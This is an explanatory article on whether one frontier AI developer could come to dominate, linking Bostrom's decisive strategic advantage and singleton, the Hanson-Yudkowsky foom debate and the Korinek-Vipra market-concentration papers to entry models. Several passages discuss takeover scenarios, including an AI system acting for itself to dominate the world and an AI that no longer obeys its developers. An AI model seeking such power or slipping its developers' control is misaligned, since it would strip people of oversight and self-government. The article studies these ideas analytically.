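# Competition economics and the question of a single winner in frontier AI

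## Decisive strategic advantage, market power and natural monopoly explained

Competition economics studies how firms gain and lose power over prices and rivals, and how that power affects their customers. Since the early 2020s, economists and antitrust lawyers have used it to ask whether one of the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) could come to dominate the market. Writers on the dangers of AI had already spent years asking whether one developer could come to dominate the world. Both questions concern a lead that helps its holder get further ahead until there is a single winner. Their answers can differ, however, because power over customers and power over governments depend on different things.

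### Dominating the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on what might happen once machines outthink people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system acting for itself.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. A technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a would-be ruler has to withstand every counterattack, including future ones. Under a newer definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how other countries may react to powerful American AI,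 the holder must be able to get its way across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

If someone used such an advantage to the full, the result would be a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. A singleton could form without conquest, for instance if all advanced cultures came to share the same values. It could also form if the holder of a technological lead used it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long trend from bands to chiefdoms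 to states to international bodies. Because that trend runs over millennia, it is little help in judging whether a particular company could form a singleton within a few years.

### Power over a market

*Market power* is far more ordinary than a decisive strategic advantage. A firm has it when it can keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing its customers. A dry cleaner on a convenient corner has a little, because some people will pay slightly more to avoid walking another block or two. That example comes from *Competition and Monopoly*, a 2008 report that the U.S. Department of Justice withdrew a year later but that is still a useful collection of the Supreme Court's definitions. The Court defines *monopoly power*, which is greater than market power, as "the power to control prices or exclude competition". It must also last. Having monopoly power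 is not in itself illegal under American law, but gaining or keeping it through anticompetitive conduct is.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes between direct and indirect ways of looking for market power. Direct evidence comes from the market as it is now, such as whether prices rose after two firms merged. Quality is harder to measure, so courts sometimes consider how easily customers can switch and new firms can enter, on the theory that quality suffers when switching and entry are difficult. Indirect evidence comes from the market's structure. An economist uses the market's costs and technology to infer how many firms it is likely to support. When a market is still taking shape, forecasters have to rely mostly on this structural evidence.

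Direct evidence of market power is easy to misread in an industry with high fixed costs, which stay the same however much a firm sells. The standard measure is the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), divided by price. Suppose a program cost $10 million to write, sells for $10 a copy and costs $1 a copy to deliver. Its index is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9, which would suggest a monopoly. Yet if the firm sells a million copies, it loses $1 million. *The Enigmas of Monopoly Power* (Hovenkamp, 2025) cites an estimate that prices across manufacturing average 40 to 50 percent above marginal cost, even though not all manufacturers are monopolists.

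Market share, the usual starting point in court, can overstate a firm's power. American judges have treated 90 percent as enough for monopoly power and 33 percent as too little, and the judge in the 2025 case against Meta, Facebook's owner, observed that the Supreme Court had never found such power below 75 percent. But as Hovenkamp points out, even a firm with 90 percent has no power over price if its rivals can expand immediately and at no cost, because they will supply whatever the leader withholds. Digital firms can often expand this way, but AI companies fit the pattern less well because every answer a model gives uses time on expensive chips.

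### Natural monopoly

A *natural monopoly* is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more firms could. The economist William Baumol gave the idea its formal test in 1977. Write C(Q) for the total cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are *subadditive* if, however one divides the output,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Goldstein and Salib illustrate natural monopoly with a factory big enough to meet world demand for ping-pong balls. Suppose the factory costs $100,000 to build and each ball then costs $1 to make. One firm making 50,000 balls spends $150,000. Two firms making 25,000 balls each spend $125,000 each, or $250,000 in total. The extra $100,000 is the price of the second factory, and it stays the same however the two firms divide production.

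Average cost in this example falls as output rises, which is what *economies of scale* means. The economist Eli Noam describes scale economies and natural monopoly as closely related but not identical. For a firm with one product, economies of scale over the whole range of demand are enough to make a natural monopoly, but they aren't necessary. *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow, 2007) uses the cost function C = 1 + q², where q is a firm's output. Average cost is lowest at q = 1 and rises after that, yet at a total output of 1.2 one firm spends 2.44, while two firms making 0.6 each spend 2.72 in total. One firm remains the cheaper option until total output reaches √2, about 1.41. Above that the market is no longer a natural monopoly. At an output of 2, for example, one firm spends 5 and two firms spend 4 in total.

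In that example, demand grows while the technology stays the same. Whether a market is a natural monopoly therefore depends on both costs and demand. It can't be determined by counting sellers, because one firm may be able to serve a market more cheaply than the three competing in it, and a market with a single seller may have room for five.

Subadditive costs also don't guarantee that one firm will take over the market, or that it could charge what it liked if it did. Joskow sets out the theory of contestable markets, which Baumol, Panzar and Willig published in 1982. In this theory, newcomers can enter and leave the market at no cost, so a lone firm can't charge more than its average cost. At any higher price, a newcomer would undercut it and take all its sales.

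The outcome is different when there are *sunk costs*, money that a firm cannot get back by leaving. Once the first ping-pong factory is built, anyone considering a second can foresee that the two would compete the price down to the $1 that a ball costs to make, and neither would recover its $100,000. So nobody builds a second factory, and the first firm is safe from competition.

### What AI developers make and sell

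An AI developer has both fixed costs and costs that rise with use. *Training* builds a model by using large numbers of specialised chips to adjust it, on vast collections of text and increasingly on practice problems, until it performs well. *Inference* runs the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, but pays for inference on every request. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) treats fine-tuning a model for each new area of use as a further, smaller fixed cost.

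A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers set during training, anyone may download and run. A company with its own chips can offer such a model without having paid to train it, which seriously complicates the ping-pong argument.

### Four sources of increasing returns

Fixed costs are only one reason a large supplier may widen its lead over a small one. Economists use the term *increasing returns* for any case where size itself brings further advantage. Strong increasing returns can tip a market from several rivals to one dominant firm. Four sources of increasing returns matter for AI.

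Economies of scale and scope both lower a supplier's costs. *Economies of scope* exist when making several products together costs less than making them separately. AI models seem an obvious case, since the same model can edit prose, plan a holiday and check computer code. When a firm makes many products, economies of scale without economies of scope don't make it a natural monopoly. Joskow borrows an example from Sharkey in which producing q₁ units of one good and q₂ of another costs q₁ + q₂ + (q₁q₂)^(1/3). Doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost, so there are economies of scale. But making 8 units of each good costs 20 in one firm and only 16 in two specialised firms, so the specialised firms can undercut the one that makes both.

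A product has *network effects* when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as Facebook did. *The Economics and Regulation of Network Industries* classes these effects as demand-side economies because they work through customers. They can produce a single winner but often don't. TikTok, X and YouTube, for example, all coexist with Facebook. Network effects can also run in reverse. MySpace was once the large network, but its users left quickly when Facebook offered something better.

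A *data feedback loop* also starts from the number of users. More users yield more data, the developer uses the data to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib, like the antitrust scholars they criticise, count this as a network effect, but it is better treated separately. Someone who joins Facebook wants the other people on it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form benefits from its other customers only if the developer learns from them. A rival can get round the loop with another source of data, but it has no substitute for the friends a person has on Facebook.

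The last source, *user inertia*, does not make the product better. Customers stay because switching would take time, money or effort, even when a competitor's product is as good. A company can therefore keep its lead after the advantages that created it are gone. Inertia protects the leader less when customers use several competing suppliers at once, known as *multi-homing*, because they have already done the work of switching.

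### Monopoly without domination, and domination without sales

A company could have all of these advantages, sell every AI model on Earth, and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage. Governments can tax a monopolist, regulate its prices, break it up or take it over, whereas a singleton would itself have the power to levy taxes.

In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book led by KatjaGrace (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano judged that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to lose its assets to force than to start stealing the world's resources and get away with it. If a team with a budget of a billion dollars became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would have a modest fraction of world output. Christiano was answering another participant, who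 had argued that a project needn't control half the economy if it controls the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. That is true, but control of armies is military power, which a firm doesn't acquire by selling its products.

To gain a decisive military advantage, the leader in AI would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which would be hard. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, the leader would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that the leader must bring the expected harm from a retaliatory attack below a disastrous level, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Even a very large share of the chatbot market would not disable a rival's nuclear submarines. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), on the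 contest to build AI that matches people across the board, adds practical obstacles. Robotics has progressed slowly, so a lead in software may not turn quickly into weapons. Foreign spies can steal models at current levels of security, and a state that expects to be subjugated has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb the project first. The point about robotics may well become outdated, but the incentive to strike first grows stronger as the leader gets closer.

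A state could also gain a decisive strategic advantage without having any customers. Shulman (2011) imagined a state that launches a crash programme, gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, and uses it to set off an *intelligence explosion*, a steep acceleration in which AI drives further technical progress. Rivals only months behind might then be many technological generations behind. Shulman argued that such a lead would be far more likely than a one-generation lead to let the state safely disarm its nuclear rivals. The programme could have no revenue, and an antitrust authority would find no market share to measure. This scenario depends on the acceleration. If the technology instead spread gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, as *The Manhattan Trap* concedes to the sceptics.

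Economic dominance may lead to strategic dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a path that begins with AI systems that can directly replace human workers. Their developer could gain a large economic advantage without improving the systems' capabilities further, and might then turn that advantage into stable control. This last step is the doubtful one, because governments would have to leave the developer's assets alone long enough for it to happen.

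Decisive strategic advantage, market power and natural monopoly each call for different evidence. Economic models can show how many developers could survive a given level of fixed costs, and when a lead in user data grows or closes, if their assumptions hold. Cost and investment records help establish whether costs are subadditive. Data on prices, entry, turnover and switching provide direct evidence of market power, while official inquiries and court cases reveal contracts and control over chips, cloud computing and distribution that prices alone would hide. Shulman's scenario could unfold without showing up in any of this evidence. Evidence for or against it has to come from measurements or, less reliably, forecasts of how much AI speeds up its own development.

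## How the fear of one dominant developer became a competition question

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist James Miller wrote a guest post, as did Carl Shulman, who later described how a state with sole access to advanced AI might disarm its rivals. The posts fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

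Yudkowsky thought this could happen inside one project. Designing AI takes intelligence, so a machine that was better than people at thinking in general would also be better at designing its successor. The successor would design a still better machine, and so on. After weeks, or perhaps hours, the latest machine might be able to take over the world.

Hanson agreed that intelligent machines could transform the economy, but expected the gains to spread. *Economics Of The Singularity*, which Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum the same year, gives part of the reason. Most small improvements to a technology come from the people who build and use it rather than from research labs, so a technology tends to improve more when more people use it. The parts of a large system improve at different times, which makes its overall progress smooth, and the world economy should progress most smoothly of all. A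 lone project would have to outdo all those builders and users.

Competition economists later used much the same mechanism, in the form of the data feedback loop, to predict concentration. Hanson's more hopeful conclusion holds only if improvements leak to everyone else.

Neither debater could point to an AI that did useful AI research, so they argued from analogies. Yudkowsky drew on the evolution of the human brain, and Hanson on the spread of farming and industry. They did not reach agreement, but people were already describing the dispute in economic terms. A post on the economics site Econlib, which sided with Hanson when the book came out, described foom as leading to a "dramatic first-mover advantage", a term from business strategy. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated self-improvement as a kind of reinvestment, in which an AI uses its intelligence to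 become more intelligent and the outcome depends on how large the return is.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It compares the leader's head start over the runner-up with the length of the *takeoff*, the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In past technological races, the head start was typically between a few months and a few years. A six-month head start would be decisive if the takeoff lasted six weeks, because the leader would finish before anyone else began. If the takeoff lasted ten years, several projects would go through it together. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible with a takeoff of intermediate length.

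### Economists study the AI industry

Meanwhile, economists were asking what AI would do to ordinary markets. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, wrote "Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization" (2018) about the companies that supply AI and the industries that adopt it. He considered three ways size might help a supplier. Its average costs might fall, it might have network effects, or it might learn by doing, making its product better or cheaper with experience.

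Varian doubted that data alone would protect a leader. Many firms can use the same data at once, and each extra batch of examples improves a model less than the one before. A company also has to invest to learn anything from the data it collects. Varian's employer, Google, had an interest in this conclusion because it was fighting European antitrust cases at the time. But outsiders can measure for themselves whether the returns to data diminish.

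Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, was more worried. Narechania's "Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly" (2022) argues that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing are very expensive and network effects are strong. A supplier without competitors could misuse personal data or produce biased results and still keep its users. Narechania proposed reviving the legal tradition of regulating natural monopolies.

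Varian and Narechania wrote about suppliers that operate under a government. A machine that takes over the world has no part in either argument.

### One paper, several versions

The two lines of thought came together in September 2023 in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), a working paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The paper examines the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Jai Vipra had a fellowship from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which researches the risks of advanced AI. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also listed GovAI as an affiliation.

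"Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models", a 2023 paper by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because training costs are high, running costs are low, and chips, data and skilled researchers are scarce. They expected plenty of competition among less capable models. A single frontier producer would avoid duplicated training costs but would have great market power. The paper was partly a reply to a Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, which claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI was safe from open competitors.

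The stakes were also higher than those Varian and Narechania had considered. If AI models can do most kinds of work, their developers may end up competing for the entire economy.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) revised *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* several times while the market changed. They presented a new version to a panel of the journal *Economic Policy* in April, retitled the paper *Concentrating Intelligence* that October, and released another revision in November.

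| Version | The market at the time | Where the market was heading | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vipra and Korinek, September 2023 | OpenAI clearly ahead | Towards natural monopoly at the frontier | Lasting advantages go only to incumbents that invest even more |
| Korinek and Vipra, April 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind well ahead of the rest | Towards concentration at the frontier | A footnote warns of a snowballing lead and a large monopoly |
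| Korinek and Vipra, November 2024 | Fierce competition, with 16 labs past the original GPT-4 | Possibly towards greater concentration in future | The main text describes an intelligence feedback loop |

GPT-4 put OpenAI in front in 2023. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed its original version on a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two models' answers. *Neural Network Effects*, a summary for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, had counted 14 companies the month before. In November, the top-ranked model had only about a 55 percent chance of beating the second on a given request. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had entered the top three within 17 months of its founding.

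Korinek and Vipra later described 2023 as a time when GPT-4 alone had a significant technological lead. Their original account, however, put Google's PaLM 2 close to GPT-4 in ability and attributed OpenAI's position partly to the commercial success of ChatGPT. Even so, they had expected a concentrated frontier with competition behind it, and a year later competition was fierce at the frontier too.

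They kept the warning, citing the history of digital platforms. Many of those markets also began with a first mover, followed by a rush of new entrants and years of heavy losses. The companies accepted the losses because each hoped to be a survivor. Eventually most gave up, and the one or few that remained earned monopoly profits. If AI follows this pattern, fierce competition today is a poor predictor of how many developers will be left in ten years.

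That argument is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because both one leader and many rivals would fit it. Korinek and Vipra argue that the outcome depends on whether the investment needed for a frontier model grows faster than the profits developers expect. If it does, the market would have room for fewer firms. In 2024 they thought it unclear which would grow faster.

Korinek and Vipra also became more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". By November 2024 they wrote that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration in the future". Their policy advice softened within a month. In October 2024 they wrote that antitrust authorities "should aim to prevent" market tipping and the risks of vertical integration, but in November they wrote that authorities "may want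 to analyze" them. The 2025 version in *Economic Policy* kept the "may" in its abstract. Summaries for the public were blunter. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* presented the April 2024 version as a warning about "dominant firms", and INET urged policymakers to act swiftly against a winner-take-all outcome.

On self-improvement, by contrast, the paper became more alarming. The 2023 version relied on a *Harvard Business Review* theory of when being first in a market gives a lasting advantage. Under that theory, rapid technical change hurts pioneers, so if models could improve themselves, only companies that spent heavily on research, production and marketing at the same time would keep their lead. In a footnote seven months later, self-improvement was instead the leader's great advantage and could leave "the competition ever further behind".

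The October version moved this idea into the main text, named it the intelligence feedback loop and added a condition. A lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, and can keep extending its lead as long as further progress doesn't get too hard too quickly. If a model could improve itself without human help, the result would be what the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. This scenario was close to Yudkowsky's from 2008, but it ended in a monopoly.

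### What each idea became

Bostrom's singleton resembles a monopoly in that neither faces a rival strong enough to hold it in check. But a singleton needs authority rather than the hold on customers that makes a firm a monopoly, and it may have no products at all.

Korinek and Vipra recast self-improvement as a form of increasing returns. Yudkowsky had described a machine that redesigns itself, while they describe a company that uses its models to help its own staff. They noted that AI was already producing more than a quarter of Google's new code. Their version is easier to study because it allows for partial automation and gradual acceleration. Yudkowsky's 2013 question about how much further progress each improvement produces still applies.

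Bostrom asked whether a leader's head start would last until the end of a takeoff. When this became a competition question, the concern shifted to whether the leader would have a durable share of the market. A company can easily have one without the other. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69 percent of spending on generative AI, counting Microsoft's products built on them. By the following November, OpenAI's technical lead was small, but it was still well ahead in users and revenue. User inertia may let a company's market share outlast its head start by years. A lab could also be far ahead with a model that it hasn't sold to anyone.

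The fear that one developer would take over the world became a concern about economic and political power. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek warned of fairly familiar dangers, such as a dominant developer lobbying for rules that suit it or cutting off businesses that depend on its model. In the November 2024 version, they also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can do, and warned that concentration could then bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" far beyond economics. Competition policy would become a check on that power as well as a way to keep prices down. They did not explain how a company would turn control of the market into control of a government, although their larger claim depends on that step.

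### What dropped out

In the competition version of the fear, the companies that control advanced AI hold the power. Vipra and Korinek treat AI that malfunctions or pushes people out of important decisions as a safety risk, separate from market dominance. For Yudkowsky and Bostrom, the AI itself might dominate. Breaking up its developer would do little good if the AI no longer obeyed any of the resulting companies.

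Antitrust law does not deal with military force, and the subject disappeared almost entirely once the fear of one dominant developer became a competition question. Earlier, Hanson and Yudkowsky had exchanged posts with titles such as "Total Tech Wars" and "Not Taking Over the World". Bostrom had asked why the United States did not use its brief monopoly on nuclear weapons to rule the world, and whether an AI would show the same restraint.

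States still had a role, but a smaller one. Korinek and Vipra describe them as regulators and as backers of the chip industry, citing more than $50 billion from the American CHIPS Act, €43 billion from its European counterpart and a $47.5 billion Chinese fund. The 2023 version of their paper treated the race with China mainly as something technology companies bring up when lobbying. Neither version describes a government trying to win the race for itself.

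Developers still kept secrets for commercial reasons. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and design, which made it harder for newcomers to catch up. The larger problem is that a developer can hide how far ahead it is. The intelligence feedback loop depends on the models a lab has internally. The leaderboard that showed sixteen labs past GPT-4 ranked only public models, so it was good evidence of competition for customers but much weaker evidence about the loop.

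By 2026 an official body could introduce the subject in terms of economic growth, without mentioning these fears. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) does so by linking the productivity gains people expect from AI to broad access to affordable tools, which depends largely on markets that newcomers can enter and where customers can switch suppliers easily. This is a sensible place for a competition authority to start, since it can act on prices and contracts but not on military power.

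### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Some critics of corporate power thought the older fear was harmful. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, argued in November 2023 that talk of human extinction distracted from the power a few technology companies already had. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made a similar complaint. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already controlled much of the cloud computing and data that AI developers need, whereas extinction was speculative.

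The companies' own behaviour gave the critics some support. The heads of OpenAI and Google both called for more regulation in 2023. Vipra and Korinek pointed out that much of the cost of complying with rules is fixed, so a large company can bear it more easily than a newcomer. They also noted that OpenAI was expressing concern about safety while rapidly releasing products. This shows that companies could benefit from the fear of AI, but not that the fear was unfounded or that it left regulators with less time for antitrust.

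The reply is that both sides are worried about concentrated power. Someone who fears that one company will control AGI has good reason to care who controls the chips and data centres today. Vipra's work is an example of this shared concern. In the same month as the Brookings paper, Vipra published a study of computing power for AI Now with Sarah Myers West. Vipra was working with one institute that emphasised the dangers of advanced AI and another that thought such talk could be a distraction.

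The reply works less well for an AI that nobody controls, because no company would hold the power. The two groups can also want opposite things. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought a monopoly run by a responsible developer would be better than a reckless race, a view that an anti-monopoly campaigner would find hard to accept.

### Influence or parallel thinking

The competition paper has clear institutional links to the safety writers. GovAI, which supported Vipra's fellowship, began as a programme at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed. The 2023 version drew its discussion of safety partly from a paper about frontier AI regulation that Korinek had written with several AI governance researchers. It also cited work on antitrust by Haydn Belfield, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. These links probably explain why a paper on market structure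 spends several pages on AI safety and races between developers.

They explain much less of the economics. Neither the 2023 bibliography nor the November 2024 version cites Bostrom, Hanson or Yudkowsky, and the list of increasing returns in the later version comes from research on digital platforms. A missing citation proves little, since Varian is missing too, and so is Narechania, who had already argued in print that machine learning could be a natural monopoly. But anyone trained in economics who sees high fixed costs and low running costs is likely to think of natural monopoly, even without having read Bostrom.

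The intelligence feedback loop looks the most like a borrowing from the safety community, but its wording can be traced through the paper's own drafts. In the September 2023 draft, Korinek and Vipra wrote in a passage about first movers that self-improvement would make technical change "rapid and sustained". They repeated the phrase in the April 2024 footnote and again in October, when they first named Good beside it. Yudkowsky had also started from Good in 2013, so the resemblance may come from a shared source. The safety community very probably influenced which questions Korinek and Vipra asked, but most of their answers came from the economics of platforms and first movers.

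## Economic models of fixed costs: how many developers can survive

Korinek and Vipra left open whether the cost of a frontier model would grow faster than the profits developers expect from one. Economists have simple models for estimating how many firms can survive such a race. In most of them, companies first decide whether to enter the market, which costs each a fixed amount F, and those that enter then compete for customers. A company enters only if it expects its second-stage earnings to cover F, so companies keep entering until one more would make a loss. For an AI developer, F is mainly the cost of training, and the second stage is the sale of answers.

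The number of survivors depends on how hard the companies compete once they are in.

### Identical products and price competition

In Bertrand competition, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand, firms sell identical products and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose two developers have each spent $1 billion training equally good models, and answering requests costs each of them $2 per million *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. If one developer charges $10, the other can take the whole market by charging $9.99. The first then drops to $9.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches $2, where neither can gain from another cut. At that price, each developer covers the cost of answering requests but recovers none of the $1 billion. A company that foresees this won't train the second model.

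One firm therefore remains, and it can charge a monopoly price. The prospect of fierce competition keeps other firms from entering. Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, finds the same pattern across a wide range of models, with fewer firms able to enter when price competition after entry is tougher.

Several firms can survive with identical products if they avoid undercutting each other. In one of Polo's examples, N firms meet repeatedly and can hold the monopoly price as long as N is at most 1/(1 − δ), where δ is how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.8, five firms can hold that price. With six, each firm's share is so small that it would earn more by cutting its price and taking the whole market for one period, even though a price war would follow.

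The frontier AI market in 2024 looked rather like Bertrand's model. Korinek and Vipra reported that prices barely covered the leading labs' running costs. Meta gave away its Llama models, which they took to mean that competition had pushed the price of the model itself to zero. Meta stayed in the market because it earned its money from advertising and didn't need to recover Llama's training cost. The entry calculation assumes that every company must recover the fixed cost F by selling access to its model. A company with other reasons to train a model, or with government backing, can stay in a market where Bertrand's model predicts that only one firm will survive.

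Low prices may also reflect a choice to put growth ahead of short-term profit. In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), the economist Alex Smolin sees a sign of this in the flat price per token, without volume discounts, that developers charge software builders. Developers might charge the same prices whether they are trying to gain market share or are trapped in a price war.

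### Quantity competition

Competition is milder in Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model, where firms choose how much to supply and the price settles at the level where customers will buy all of it. *Oligopoly made simple* (2007) explains that the two models predict very different levels of competition in a market with few firms.

Cournot's model, in which firms choose quantities, may suit AI developers better than it first appears, even though they post prices online. The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that firms which first build capacity and then compete on price can end up with Cournot's result. AI developers similarly commit to chips and data centres well before they know their sales. However, the 1983 result can fail under different assumptions about which customers get served when the cheapest firm runs out of capacity.

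Suppose customers spend a fixed total S on AI each year, whatever the price, and that N identical firms can each serve a unit of demand at cost c. A firm that supplies more pushes down the price of everything it sells, so it stops before the price falls to c. The price settles at

P = cN/(N − 1),

which means that each firm keeps 1/N of its revenue after paying for inference. Its revenue is S/N, so it earns S/N² towards its fixed cost. The firms can all survive if S/N² is at least F. The largest sustainable number is therefore

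N = √(S/F),

rounded down to a whole firm.

If S is $36 billion and F is $1 billion, six firms can survive, each earning just enough to cover its $1 billion fixed cost. With a seventh, each would earn about $0.73 billion, which is less than its fixed cost, and so make a loss. Because the number of firms grows with the square root of market size, the market has to quadruple to make room for twice as many firms.

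Now suppose that spending doubles every year while the cost of a competitive model triples.

| Years from the start | Total spending, S | Fixed cost, F | S/F | Firms that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $36 billion | $1 billion | 36 | 6 |
| 1 | $72 billion | $3 billion | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | $144 billion | $9 billion | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | $288 billion | $27 billion | 10.7 | 3 |
| 4 | $576 billion | $81 billion | 7.1 | 2 |

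After four years, customers are spending sixteen times as much, but only two of the six firms are left. If spending had tripled every year, as the fixed cost did, all six would have survived. Korinek and Vipra describe this race between spending and fixed costs, in which the number of survivors depends on the ratio of S to F. One cannot infer concentration from a training cost of $81 billion without knowing the size of the market that has to pay for it.

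It is realistic to assume that F triples each year. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems grew about 3.1-fold a year over fifteen years. They also suspect that some companies had already realised the market could support fewer and fewer developers, and think this played an important part in several deals. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own models, alongside a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai.

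The number of firms that can survive may not be the number that serves the public best. Polo shows that when products are identical, free entry brings in too many firms, because a newcomer counts all its sales as a gain even though it takes many of them from rivals. In the $36 billion example, the sum of customers' gains and firms' profits is highest with four firms. The fifth and sixth spend $2 billion on training largely to win business from the others. This calculation leaves out any value in having more companies try different ideas, or in keeping any one of them from becoming too powerful.

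It also assumes that the firms have equal costs. Suppose only two are left in the $36 billion market, and one can run its model at half the other's cost. The cheaper firm takes two thirds of sales and earns $16 billion before training costs, while its rival earns $4 billion. If a competitive model costs $5 billion to train, the rival has to leave. Two equal firms would have earned $9 billion each, enough for both to stay. A difference in running costs can therefore leave only one firm in the market, even if S and F don't change.

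### When developers choose how much to spend

A ping-pong manufacturer has to take the cost of a factory as given, but an AI developer chooses how much to spend on a training run and may spend more to beat its rivals. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) studies costs of this kind, which economists call *endogenous sunk costs* because firms set them. The book's main example is advertising, and it tests the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Spending on research and model training fits the same description.

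A growing market attracts more firms when fixed costs are outside the firms' control. But if firms choose how much to spend on quality, growth also gives existing firms a reason to spend more, because the same improvement now brings in more revenue. The cost of competing therefore rises with the market, and newcomers may be no better off than before.

In Sutton's model, firms enter, choose their quality, and then compete on quantity, as in Cournot. Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar. Let β be the elasticity of cost with respect to quality, so that making a product 1 percent better costs about β percent more. Two conditions determine the number of firms.

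The first is free entry, which means that fixed cost uses up what each firm earns:

F = S/N².

The second is that no firm can gain by spending a little more or a little less on quality. Better quality wins customers from the other firms, and the extra earnings have to equal the extra cost:

2S(N − 1)²/N³ = βF.

Put S/N² in place of F in the second equation and S cancels, leaving

N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

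This version holds when cost is a pure power of quality. It follows from the equations in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011), which restates Sutton's model.

If β is 4, the formula gives about 3.7 firms, so the market has room for three. If β is 10, it gives about 6.9, so there is room for six. The size of the market doesn't change these numbers. With β at 4 and customers spending $36 billion, the three firms would each spend about $2.7 billion on training. If customers spent $360 billion, there would still be three firms, each spending about $27 billion on training.

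In the Cournot table, fixed costs rise independently of revenue until hardly any firm can pay them, whereas in Sutton's model they rise because revenue is rising, so they can't outgrow it forever. The market stays concentrated without becoming a monopoly. The formula allows at least two firms whenever doubling quality at least doubles the cost.

A larger β, which means more steeply diminishing returns to compute, would leave room for more developers, even though it makes quality more expensive. Suppose a developer's model improves as some power of the compute spent on training it. If making the model twice as good takes 16 times the compute, β is 4, because 2⁴ = 16. If it takes 1,024 times the compute, β is 10. When β is 10, outspending a rival gains so little that each developer stops at a smaller training run, and the market can pay for more of them. When β is 4, a big spender can pull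 well ahead, and the others must match it or leave.

However, a chart of test scores against compute does not measure β, because "twice as good" here means that customers would pay twice as much. If a slightly better model can finish a job that its predecessor always failed at, customers might pay far more for it, so β could be low even if test scores barely rise with compute.

Sutton's formula also gives the maximum number of firms that could survive, so the actual number may be lower. *Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews fifteen years of research using this method, which economists call the "bounds approach". Because the details of any one industry are hard to observe, researchers look for limits that hold across many kinds of competition.

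Concentration of this kind can be good for customers. In Ford and Stern's worked example, the number of firms peaks at just over three and then slowly declines as the market grows. Prices rise, but quality rises much faster, so customers get more for each dollar. Customers gain this much partly because free entry in the model uses up the firms' profits. If something else blocked entry, the remaining firms could keep more of the gain.

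### Products that differ

Some customers who prefer one company's model will stay even when another is a cent cheaper. Each developer can therefore charge more than its running costs and use the difference to help pay for training. Differentiation between models thus raises the number of firms that a market of a given size can support.

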